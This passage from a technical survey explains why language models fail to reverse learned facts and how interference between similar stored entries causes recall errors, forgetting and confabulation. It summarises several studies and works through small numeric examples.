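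The derivation treats each cell as a free parameter, but in a real transformer the cells come from a product of several matrices, so changing one can alter others. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for a one-layer transformer whose table is a product of two matrices. After training on forward facts alone, the correct reverse answer is still tied with every other name of its kind.

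### Models trained to answer in both directions

Some training methods do produce models that reverse facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry examined whether such models have learned one entry or two. They compared three training objectives:

- **Next-token prediction** is the usual left-to-right training.
- **Masked language modelling** hides some of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides.
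- **Masked fine-tuning** shows a left-to-right model a copy of the text with blanks, followed by the complete text, and trains it to predict only the complete text. After reading "___ played its first gig at the Boardwalk", the model has to produce "Oasis".

The training data contained most facts in both orders, which taught the models that the relations were reversible. The test used facts that appeared in the training data only in the forward order.

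| Benchmark | Next-token prediction | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-symbol facts | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

A fourth benchmark, a hierarchy of made-up categories, gave the same overall pattern. For the two language benchmarks in the table, the researchers used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, for masked language modelling and Gemma 3 4B for the other objectives, so the gap between the last two columns may partly reflect the difference in models.

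The researchers then changed the training so that the subject was never hidden and the model never had to predict it. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three benchmarks in the table. Seeing the subject and object together was not enough to learn the reverse lookup, even with bidirectional attention. For the three-symbol facts, masked fine-tuning had some success as long as the subject was sometimes hidden. Masked language modelling succeeded reliably only when it hid both the subject and the object.

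This is strong evidence about what training a model needs, because the researchers changed the training and observed the result. Forward recall has the same need. In a further experiment, they trained a masked model on forward facts without ever hiding the object. When they asked for the object in the forward direction, the model scored 0%, although the object had been visible at every training step. Models apparently learn to produce only what training requires them to predict, and forward training doesn't require them to predict the answer to a reverse question.

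The successful models took account of the direction of the relation and had not just learned that two names go together. The researchers tested this by putting the object in the subject's place and keeping the relation. For example, after training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models were given "glon are more dangerous than", and they never answered "femp".

### Distances between a fact and its reverse

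To check whether a fact and its reverse share an entry, the researchers recorded the activity that Meng and colleagues call an MLP key, but at the position where the model produces its answer. They compared this activity for a forward fact with the activity for its reverse and for other facts, using cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) averaged over 20 facts.

Under both masking objectives, the representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse. With masked fine-tuning, other facts about the same subject were closer to the forward fact than the reverse was. With masked language modelling, the reverse was about as far away as an unrelated fact, and much further away than the baseline available for that objective, the distance between states for the same fact with and without the answer hidden.

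The vectors for a fact and its reverse could be far apart and still be connected by a rule. In some word embeddings, the difference between "man" and "king" is nearly the same as the difference between "woman" and "queen". If reversal worked this way, subtracting the reverse's vector from the forward fact's vector should give a recognisable result. The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from those between a fact and some other fact.

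With masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish comparisons between a fact and its reverse from comparisons between unrelated facts or facts that shared a relation. With masked language modelling, it mainly confused fact-reverse comparisons with comparisons between facts about the same subject. The researchers conclude that models trained with either objective store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. They infer from the distances that masked fine-tuning groups facts by subject more strongly than masked language modelling does, but they infer the opposite from the probe.

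The distances are limited evidence that a fact and its reverse have separate representations, because the states at the answer position would differ even if an earlier layer had used a single shared entry. The forward state has to promote "Boardwalk" and the reverse state has to promote "Oasis". With masked fine-tuning, facts about the same subject stayed fairly close despite having different answers, but their prompts share the subject, while a fact and its reverse have different entities in both the prompt and the answer. Measurements at earlier positions and layers, before the model has selected an output, would be a fairer test.

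The probe also cannot exclude a systematic nonlinear mapping, as the researchers note, and it can miss some linear ones. Suppose a model represented a fact by two numbers, one for each entity, and reversed it by swapping them. The fact (1, 3) would become (3, 1), with a difference of (−2, 2), and the fact (4, 2) would become (2, 4), with a difference of (2, −2). Both reversals follow the same linear rule, but the differences point in opposite directions and average to zero. A logistic regression, the kind of probe used here, would find no common direction.

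The simplest interpretation is still that language models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, mainly because of the training experiments. The geometric results are compatible with this, but they would probably have looked similar in some models that store both in a shared entry.

### Shared components

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, report a result that seems to favour shared storage. A circuit is the part of a model that matters for a given answer. To find one, they represented the model as a graph whose nodes include attention heads and MLP layers, then removed one connection at a time. They left a connection out if removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by less than a threshold. They studied TinyLlama and two sizes of GPT-2.

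Yao and colleagues chose facts about a relation between superheroes and people that the model could recall in both directions, then compared the circuits for the two directions. About 70% of the nodes overlapped, and the attention heads that carried information to the last position were identical. The researchers suggest that the model may store the related information in the same place.

"The same place" is a loose description because a whole MLP layer counts as one node. A layer holds thousands of keys, so two lookups can pass through it using different ones. Similarly, an attention head can move information from an entity to the last position for both Oasis and the Boardwalk, even if no entry links them.

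Other results in the paper indicate how much overlap to expect between different questions. The circuit for a two-step question, such as one about the official currency of someone's home country, contained 70.3% of the nodes in the circuit for its second step. One attention head appeared in the circuits for both official languages and official currencies. An overlap of 70% is therefore ordinary for related questions. The overlap in connections between nodes was only 45.3% in the two-step case, and the paper doesn't report the connection overlap for reversed facts.

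The sample was also narrow. It covered one relation, and the three models ranked the right answer among their top ten tokens for only 28, 35 and 50 of its 100 facts in the forward direction. The overlap shows that both lookups use much of the same machinery. Showing that they use the same entry would require changing the entry through one direction and checking whether the answer in the other direction also changed.

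### Why masked diffusion models suffer less

Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, on facts about parents and children stated in one order. Masked diffusion models learn by filling in randomly placed blanks. When questioned in the reverse direction, the two models answered 44 to 54% of questions correctly, compared with 0.5 to 16% for three autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right.

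The usual explanation is that hiding the subject teaches the model to recover it from the object. Jeon and colleagues consider this incomplete because it doesn't explain how the learning transfers to a different word order. Training on "___ is B" teaches the model to find A when B comes after the blank, but the reverse question "B is ___" puts B before it.

Their answer relies on how attention handles position. In a one-layer model, the contribution of B to the logit of A is the product of two quantities:

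contribution = α × Y(A, B)

Here α is the attention from the blank to B, and Y(A, B) is the table cell for reading B and producing A. Most current models encode position with RoPE, which rotates the attention queries and keys by an angle that depends on position but does not change the value vectors. Moving B to the other side of the blank therefore changes α but not Y(A, B). Training on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B), and the model can use this higher value to answer the reverse question as long as the blank still attends to B.

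Whether a fact and its reverse share a representation depends on the position encoding. The researchers prove that, under RoPE, the attention scores for the two arrangements are positively correlated on average. The proof relies on statistical assumptions about queries and keys that they do not establish for practical models. Under ALiBi, which only adds a distance penalty, the correlation is perfect. Absolute position embeddings add a position vector to the token, so moving B also changes the content that the blank receives.

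They tested this by changing only the position encoding in one-layer models. The models learned pairs of letters in one order, separated or surrounded by filler symbols. For sequences of ten symbols, the accuracies were:

| Position encoding | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The order was the same for sequences of 20 symbols. A one-layer autoregressive model learned the forward pairs almost perfectly and scored 0% in reverse. The evidence for LLaDA is less direct. Attention scores for the two arrangements were positively correlated, and the probability of the correct reverse answer rose during forward-only fine-tuning, but the researchers did not change the mechanism to see whether reversal got worse.

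The two arrangements share the entry from B to A. The forward question "A is ___" uses a different entry, Y(B, A), which the model learns when training hides the object. On this account, a masked diffusion model can reverse a fact because it learns both entries separately, even from text in a single order. This agrees with the two-entry reading of masked language models.

### The identity bridge

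Ma and colleagues coupled the two directions without hiding tokens or reversing any text. They added statements that carry no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. The facts themselves still appear only in the forward direction, as in "Alice's husband is Bob".

The explanation lies in which of many possible solutions gradient descent tends to find. In their one-layer transformer, training tends toward the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that get every training example right by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and minimising it favours tables whose columns repeat one another.

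A table for one couple shows the effect, with columns for reading "Alice" and "Bob" and rows for producing them. Forward training requires a positive number, set to 1 here, in the cell for reading "Alice" and producing "Bob". With forward facts alone, the rows are (0, x) and (1, 0), where x is the cell for the reverse fact. The nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse.

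The identity statements add a 1 wherever the model reads and produces the same name, so the rows become (1, x) and (1, 1). The nuclear norm now falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1. Filling in the reverse cell therefore makes the table simpler, although no training example required it. The two columns are then identical, so the layer represents Alice and Bob in the same way, and the relation determines which name the model produces.

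This example ignores the competition between the two names. In the full problem, the columns overlap but don't become identical, because the model must still answer "Alice" when asked for Alice's name. The proof also assumes that the vector for the reverse relation is the exact opposite of the one for the forward relation. Since "husband" raises the logits of all the husbands relative to the wives, "wife" then lowers them. A model that has not learned that the relations are opposites would lack this part of the solution.

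The experiments on a pretrained model support the theory only in part. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 100 randomly matched pairs of names. With the plain recipe, which included the sentence "The name of Bob is Bob", the model never learned to reverse the facts. When asked for the name of Bob's wife, it answered "Bob", apparently copying the word that followed "the name of". Rewording the statement about Bob as "The husband of Bob's wife is Bob" raised reverse accuracy to 6%. The paper's first version reports that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" raised it to nearly 40%, both for married couples and for parents and children.

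Name length mattered even more. Accuracy was 100% when the names were short numbers but fell to 7% for long names of three to five tokens, such as "Annaliese". Wang and Sun, who attribute the reversal curse to inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts, found a similar effect. Even when the model ranked the correct token first, its selection margin was usually small. The bridge can therefore produce the reverse association, but only reliably in conditions close to those of the proof, where each entity is a single symbol.

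### A model that learned an inverse rule

*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest counterexample to the claim that transformers cannot implement the symmetry. The researchers trained models with about 206 million parameters from scratch on the relations within 1,000 invented families. The training data included every relation for half of the families, but left out who was whose father or mother for the other half. The researchers then tested the models on these missing facts, which a model could infer from the son, daughter and spouse relations in its training data.

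Every model memorised its training data, but all of them failed the test when trained with little weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. With more weight decay, some reached nearly perfect accuracy while others still failed. Penalising the size of two matrices favours a small nuclear norm for their product, so weight decay may work here for much the same reason as the identity bridge.

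In a successful model, Kim and colleagues found that they could describe each relation by a matrix M that scores a pair of entities:

score = sᵀMo

The vectors s and o are the model's representations of the subject and the object. Swapping them and transposing the matrix gives the same score, so a single matrix can represent both a relation and its inverse. In the middle layers, matrices fitted on some families identified the right relative in other families more than 95% of the time, compared with a third for guessing within the family. The transposed matrix for "husband" worked well for "wife". A model that had failed the test showed no such structure. However, the transposition tests covered spouses and siblings, not the parent–child relations on which the models had been tested.

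The researchers also ran the kind of experiment that the circuit comparison lacked, editing one fact at a time and then checking the facts that should follow. For example, they gave a woman a new husband. Both kinds of model learned the new husband. The model with the bilinear structure usually also named the woman as his wife and updated the children's father, while the model without it almost never did. According to Kim and colleagues, existing methods for editing pretrained models have the same problem, so people who use them have to edit both directions explicitly. These failed updates are better evidence of separate entries than distances between vectors, because they show that changing one direction leaves the other unchanged.

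Edits spread further in models with a stronger bilinear structure (R² = 0.94). The researchers did not test whether removing the structure from a successful model also removed the ability, so the structure may accompany the ability without causing it. Their training data was also unusually favourable, because its 500 families showed exactly how each relation and its inverse fit together. They have not tested whether large pretrained models contain such matrices, and they doubt that a model encodes all of its knowledge in one form.

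## How similar stored entries interfere with each other

Even if a model stores a fact and its reverse as separate entries, it keeps both in the same weight matrices as everything else it has learned. This can cause errors when two entries have similar keys. A query for one can be closer to the other's key, or training on one can change what the other returns.

### When the wrong value wins

A lookup in a linear associative memory returns the sum of all stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query. If the keys and the query all have length 1, each weight is a cosine similarity, so an unwanted entry contributes to the result in proportion to its key's similarity to the query.

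Let k₁ = (1, 0) be the key for Oasis and k₂ = (0.8, 0.6) the key for another band. The query k₁ returns v₁ with weight 1 and v₂ with weight 0.8. If v₁ and v₂ are the two answers' vocabulary keys and are perpendicular unit vectors, these weights are also the logits, so the right answer's logit is 0.2 higher.

A differently worded question might produce the query (0.9, 0.436), which still has a cosine of 0.9 with k₁. It returns v₁ with weight 0.9 and v₂ with weight 0.8×0.9 + 0.6×0.436 = 0.98, so the wrong answer gets the larger weight. The query is 26° away from k₁ but only 11° away from k₂. If k₂ were (0, 1), the same query would return v₂ with weight 0.436, less than half the weight of v₁. A high cosine with the right key therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the result also depends on the other keys.

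Adding up outer products is the simplest way to fill the matrix, but another matrix returns exactly v₁ for k₁ and v₂ for k₂, with no interference. The editing method of Meng and colleagues applies a correction of this kind. But for the query (0.9, 0.436), the corrected matrix returns v₁ with weight 0.32 and v₂ with weight 0.73, so the wrong answer outweighs the right one by even more. With both matrices, the larger weight switches from one answer to the other halfway between the keys, so removing interference between the entries can't correct a query that lands nearer the wrong key.

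With more than two entries, a query that exactly matches the right key can still return the wrong answer. Add a third band with the key k₃ = (0.8, −0.6), and suppose the second and third bands first played at the same club. The query k₁ returns the right club with weight 1 and the wrong one with weight 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. A single neighbour would have the same effect if training had stored its value at twice the strength. A wrong answer can therefore outweigh the right one because several entries share it or because it is common in the training data, even if no single key is very close to the query.

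### How much overlap a memory can tolerate

A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular keys, so a memory with no interference could store only d facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a memory can hold far more if its keys can overlap slightly. They gave each key and each answer a random direction. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with a typical dot product of about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 for d = 1,000.

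Their proof follows the selection margin, the right answer's logit minus that of a competitor. For a memory of N facts, built by adding up outer products, the margin has an average of 1 and a variance of roughly

2/d + 2N/d²

An unrelated entry changes the margin by the overlap of its key with the query times the overlap of its value with the competing answers. Each overlap is about 1/√d, so the product is about 1/d. The contributions of N entries have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is about √N/d. With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the standard deviation of the margin is about 0.15, so zero is almost seven standard deviations below the average. With a million entries, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and many competitors beat the right answer.

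The number of facts, N, can therefore grow almost in proportion to d², the number of weights in the matrix. Nichani and colleagues' proof requires d² to be much larger than N(log N)⁴, according to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026). *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives an exact limit for the best possible matrix, N log N = d²/2, from a simplified version of the problem that appears to be equally hard. For d = 1,000, this gives roughly 46,000 facts, compared with 1,000 for perpendicular keys. The matrix can store this many because the model only has to rank the right answer first, not recover its vector exactly.

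The result for linear memories assumes that every key has a different answer. Without this assumption, the capacity may fall to about d, because entries that share an answer all contribute to the same logit, as the two bands did in the example.

Nichani and colleagues also proved that an MLP layer with m hidden neurons can store a number of facts nearly proportional to m×d. Their construction raises the overlap between keys to a power, which shrinks small overlaps much more than large ones. For example, cubing reduces an overlap of 0.03 to about 0.00003, but reduces an overlap of 0.8 only to about 0.51. Such a layer can therefore almost eliminate the noise from thousands of unrelated entries and still have substantial interference from one entry with a very similar key.

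When the researchers trained such memories using ordinary methods, capacity grew as the theory predicted. One-layer transformers also stored a number of facts proportional to their total number of parameters, and could use attention weights in place of some MLP weights. A separate proof shows that no other design could improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

The paper also describes plausible but wrong answers that arise even when no key is similar to any other. In a simplified transformer with perpendicular embeddings and many more subjects than relations, training passes through a stage in which the model uses the relation and ignores the subject. If asked for the capital of France, it would name the capital of a random country.

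### Overlap in trained language models

The keys in trained models don't point in random directions. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reports that MLP layers can store fewer facts when keys and values are spread unevenly across directions. Whitening, which rescales the vectors to spread them evenly, improved capacity much more for uneven vectors than for vectors that were already even.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measured how much MLP keys overlap in eleven models, including GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J and several Llama models. The study took the activations inside an MLP layer for 128 facts, whitened them, and compared every pair. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, but every layer of every model had some pairs that overlapped substantially. Within a model family, larger models had a greater share of pairs with close to zero overlap.

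One of the overlapping pairs was the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Their overlap in the first layer was above 0.95 in all four models the researchers compared, and 1.00 in GPT-J. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" overlapped just as strongly in GPT-J. When the researchers edited the first layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model also gave French as Bukovsky's native language. This result is better evidence of interference than the overlap alone, because changing one entry altered the answer for another.

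These pairs more likely overlap because of their spelling than because the facts are closely related, which is the explanation Hu and colleagues suggest. In GPT-J's first layer, attention runs in parallel with the MLP, so the MLP receives only the token at its own position. Two names that end in the same token therefore have identical keys there, whatever they refer to. "Mayakovsky" and "Bukovsky" both end in "ovsky", and the two software versions both end in "1". Later layers have more context to separate such names, although Hu and colleagues found that other pairs overlapped more in later layers.

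### Learning reversal with and without names

Names are also central to the best-known argument that similar representations contribute to the reversal curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, began by removing names and giving each person and each relation a single trainable vector of its own. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on invented facts about six pairs of inverse relations, such as husband and wife. The training data gave every fact in both directions for one set of entities, but in only one direction, chosen at random for each fact, for another set. They then tested the models on the missing directions.

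The models learned to reverse the facts. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, was between 0.81 and 0.98. A model would score 1 if it always ranked the right answer first and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. The models' scores are slightly optimistic because the best checkpoint of each run was chosen on the test questions, but they still show that an ordinary transformer trained from left to right can learn reversal without masking or reversed text.

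Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. Each token appeared in the names of ten entities, but no two entities had the same full name. Models trained in the usual way to predict the next token now got 0.0% of the reverse questions right. Changing the number of layers didn't help, and neither did using the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens.

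They propose two reasons why names make such a difference. The first is inconsistency. As Nanda also argued, a model recognises a name in its early layers but produces it in late ones. The two representations need not match, so what the model learns about Oasis as a subject may not help it produce Oasis as an answer. The second reason is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs the representation of another.

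### How learning about one entity changes another

The update rule for entanglement comes from the same mathematics as the lookup formula. Consider an MLP layer that forms the representations of two entities, a and b. Its second weight matrix is V, and reading the two names produces the activity patterns α and β inside the layer. These patterns are MLP keys in the sense of Meng and colleagues. The representations are

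a = Vα and b = Vβ

Let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the loss, so that the model would improve by moving a in the direction −g_a and b in the direction −g_b. Training can't move a and b directly and has to change V. A step of size η changes it by

change in V = −η(g_aαᵀ + g_bβᵀ)

Multiplying this by α gives the change in the representation of the first entity:

change in a = −η(α·α)g_a − η(α·β)g_b

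The first term is the correction for a. The second is the correction for b, scaled by the overlap of the two activity patterns, so it disappears only if the patterns are perpendicular.

The keys from the earlier example, α = (1, 0) and β = (0.8, 0.6), have an overlap of 0.8. Suppose a should move in the direction (1, 0) and b in the perpendicular direction (0, 1). A step of size 0.1 moves a by (0.1, 0.08) and b by (0.08, 0.1). The intended changes are perpendicular, but the actual changes point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. A training step on b alone would still move a by (0, 0.08).

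The derivation covers one layer, holds α and β fixed during the step, and leaves out the residual connection and bias terms. In a real model, training also changes the earlier layers that produce α and β. Wang and Sun expect the distortions to accumulate across layers, so the problem should be worse in deeper models.

This interference acts during learning. Wang and Sun stress that overlap is often harmless or useful afterwards, since entities with shared structure take less room to store. Recall errors occur once the weights are fixed, when the query is closer to the wrong key than to the right one, so a better query could still retrieve the answer. Entanglement affects the stored value itself, so even a query that matches the right key perfectly may return a distorted value. It may also stop the model from learning the general rule that connects a relation with its inverse. The model would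 then fail on reverse questions even if no similar name competed with the right one, which fits the results of Berglund and colleagues better than recall errors do.

### Testing the two explanations

To reduce inconsistency, Wang and Sun trained models to predict representations instead of tokens, using an adaptation of the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A few early layers turn each name into a vector, and later layers predict the answer's vector. Training pushes each prediction closer to the early layers' vector for the correct entity than to their vectors for the other entities in the same batch. The model therefore uses the same representation for Oasis whether the band is in the input or is the answer.

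These models learned to reverse facts even though they had to read names, but deeper models did worse. The table shows their mean reciprocal rank, averaged over three runs.

| Later layers for each early layer | 1 early layer | 2 early layers | 3 early layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

The decline is consistent with the prediction that entanglement accumulates over layers, but deeper models can be harder to train for other reasons. A more direct test varied the number of entities that shared each first name or surname. Performance fell consistently as more entities shared a name. When 20 entities shared each name, some of the deeper models scored close to zero.

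This experiment shows that shared names impair learning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of overlap in the update rule. More sharing also means fewer distinct tokens, so the model has to rely more on the combination of first name and surname to identify each person. A test of the rule itself would measure α·β for each pair of entities and check whether the pairs with the most overlap interfered with each other most.

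Wang and Sun also tried to separate the activity patterns. Widening the models from 768 to 1,280 dimensions helped only a little. Replacing the early layers' last MLP layer with a memory layer helped much more. A memory layer has very many slots but activates only a few for any input, so different names can use mostly separate slots. The early layers of the wider model had nearly as many effective parameters (61.1 million) as those of the memory-layer model (61.4 million), so capacity doesn't explain the improvement.

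Models that still predicted tokens failed at reversal even with memory layers, so reducing interference between similar names was not enough to remove the reversal curse. The models also needed to represent an entity the same way whether it was the subject or the answer. On this evidence, inconsistent representation is the main obstacle, and entanglement limits how well a model does once its representations are consistent.

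The remedies depend on features of the experiment that real text lacks. The researchers knew where in the model to find each entity's representation, and every name referred to exactly one entity. In ordinary text, one person can have several names, and a memory layer that kept those names apart would make it harder for the model to learn that they refer to the same person.

### Forgetting caused by similar names

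The same kind of interference appears when pretrained models learn new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mix of facts it knew well and facts it didn't know. As the model learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts, so the loss came from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself.

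To test whether similar names were responsible, the researchers taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After it learned a million new facts with realistic names, its accuracy on facts it already knew before the training was 39 points below its peak. With random identifiers, the drop was never more than 4 points, however many new facts it learned.

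The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a realistic name with tokens from an identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's last-layer representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts with each kind of name.

| Names in the new facts | Average cosine with real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
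|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an equation that closely resembles Wang and Sun's. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the logit of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan. Each increase is small, but after many new facts the total can exceed Milan's selection margin, and the model then gives the wrong country. Facts with smaller margins should therefore be easier to lose. Consistent with this, facts that the model had answered correctly only under some prompts showed a larger drop, about 21 points compared with 13 for well-known facts.

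This is the clearest evidence that similarity between entries can cause errors in a pretrained language model. The researchers chose the names and measured their similarity beforehand, so the forgetting can't have produced the similarity. But identifiers differ from city names in more than vector similarity, and the model may treat them as a different kind of thing and learn a separate rule for them. A more specific test would check whether a forgotten city takes on the country of the new place whose key is nearest to its own. That would link the error to a particular neighbour, not just to a group of similar names as the overall drop in accuracy does.

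In a further experiment, self-distillation limited how far the model's output probabilities could move from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model learned nearly as many new facts as without this limit, and its accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points instead of 15. Penalising changes to the weights worked much worse. In the experiment with realistic names, self-distillation also reduced the movement of known entities' internal representations to the level seen with random identifiers.

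Updating fewer entries can also reduce the damage. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that changing only the memory slots most relevant to new facts balanced learning and forgetting better than ordinary fine-tuning did. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with a small Qwen model on medical exam questions. The model's score rose by 2.5 points, while two measures of its earlier abilities changed by about one point or less. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model forgot more but also learned more, so part of the protection may come from changing the model less.

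Some forgetting does not depend on which entries are similar. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes small transformers whose recall of old facts collapsed during fine-tuning on new facts, then returned as training on those same new facts continued. The training had shifted the representations of all the old facts in the same way, which hid the facts without erasing them. Removing this common shift prevented the collapse. Recall either collapsed or declined steadily, depending on where the answers to the new facts lay.

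### Noise from everything a model has stored

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) attributes recall errors to the combined noise of everything a model has stored, an explanation that doesn't require similarity between particular facts. On this account, retrieving a fact returns its own signal plus noise from its overlaps with all the others. The model recalls the fact when the signal exceeds the noise. The signal is stronger for facts that appear more often in the training data. The typical overlap shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, as in the random memories of Nichani and colleagues, so larger models should have less noise.

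To test this, the researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated system checked whether the references existed and whether their details were right, and another model judged their relevance. The main analysis covered 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the formula

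quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation in quality. Model size alone accounted for 42%, and topic frequency added 18%. By these coefficients, having ten times as many parameters improves quality as much as having about 1,600 times as many scholarly works on the topic.

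Larger models also recalled more obscure work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. One would expect this if lower noise makes weaker signals retrievable.

These results support the prediction that size and frequency matter, but they are weak evidence for the mechanism. Smith and colleagues didn't measure overlaps inside the models, and they acknowledge that their data are consistent with the formula but don't rule out others. Frequent facts might be easier to recall for another reason, such as appearing in more varied wordings. The number of publications is also only an indirect measure of what the training data contained.

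In this theory, thousands of small overlaps between facts can cause errors even if no two facts are especially similar. The theory predicts how often a model will fail on a topic, but not which wrong answer it will give. The smallest models made errors that hardly look like random noise. Eight of the nine political science references that Llama 3.2 1B gave were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname "Smith" in every topic. Smith and colleagues interpret such output as templates filled with common names, which suggests that frequency explains these errors better than similarity between facts does.

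### Confident errors from limited memory

A model can make confident errors even when it uses its limited memory as well as possible. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, proved this for random facts, such as phone numbers, which a model can't infer from other facts. They treat the model as a system that takes a claim and outputs a confidence that the claim is true. True claims are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones, and the model has too little memory to record exactly which ones are true.

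One might expect such a model to forget some facts, or to give intermediate confidence to claims it can't settle. Under the usual training loss, the optimal model does neither. It gives every true claim the same high confidence, gives most false claims a confidence of zero, and gives the remaining fraction q of false claims exactly the same confidence as the true ones. The memory it needs is

bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

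Each extra bit per fact therefore halves the share of false claims that the model accepts. With ten bits per fact, it accepts about one false claim in a thousand. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that rejects these false claims also rejects all the true ones.

The theorem is about judging claims, but it suggests a difficulty for reverse lookup. Suppose a model answered the Boardwalk question by judging the claim "this band played its first gig at the Boardwalk" for each of 10,000 bands. At ten bits per fact, it would accept Oasis and about ten other bands, all with equal confidence. A model that produces an answer directly may behave differently.

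Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. Estimates from their confidence scores suggest the models stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. A pretrained Qwen model with two billion parameters stored 14 to 22% more than the minimum when fine-tuned on 10,000 random identification numbers or real book numbers.

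The proof doesn't depend on which claims resemble each other, since its error rates stay the same if the labels of all the claims are shuffled. It also doesn't specify which false claims the model will accept. In a real network, those could well be the ones whose keys lie close to the keys of true claims. Limited memory would then determine how many errors the model makes, and similarity would determine which ones. Testing this would require more than error rates. One would have to record the model's wrong answers and check whether close neighbours appear among them more often than other answers that are equally common and of the same kind.

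## How similarity between answer tokens promotes wrong answers

Even when the earlier layers retrieve the right fact without interference, the model must still turn it into a token by comparing the final query with every vocabulary key. Peng and colleagues argue that this comparison promotes wrong answers, because a query close to a correct token's key is also close to similar keys, whether or not their tokens suit the question.

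In the paper's main example, a prompt asks for black and white animals. The token "P" ranks first and leads to "Panda". Two other capital letters, "Z" and "C", lead to "Zebra" and "Cow". But "Q" ranks fourth and leads to "Quokka", a brown marsupial, while "Rac" and "Sk", which begin the raccoon and the skunk, rank only 42nd and 43rd. On this account, "Q" ranks high because its key resembles that of "P", another capital letter, even though a quokka is not much like a panda.

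### An example with three keys

Let the query be (4, 1), and let the vocabulary keys be P = (1, 0), Q = (0.95, 0.1) and Rac = (0.6, 0.8). The logits are

P: 4×1 + 1×0 = 4

Q: 4×0.95 + 1×0.1 = 3.9

Rac: 4×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 3.2

If these were the only tokens, softmax would give them probabilities of 42.5%, 38.4% and 19.1%. "Q" would be twice as likely as "Rac", although few names of black and white animals start with "Q".

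The logits of two tokens differ by at most the length of the query times the distance between their keys. The query has length 4.12, and the keys of "P" and "Q" are 0.11 apart, so any query of this length gives them logits within 0.46 of each other. Neither token can then be more than 1.6 times as likely as the other. The keys of "P" and "Rac" are 0.89 apart, so one can be up to about 40 times as likely as the other.

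Turning the query toward "Rac" doesn't solve the problem. The key of the wrong token, "Q", lies on the line between the keys of "P" and "Rac", one eighth of the way from "P", so its logit always lies between theirs and no query can rank both correct tokens above it. With the query at (4, 2), all three tokens tie with a logit of 4.

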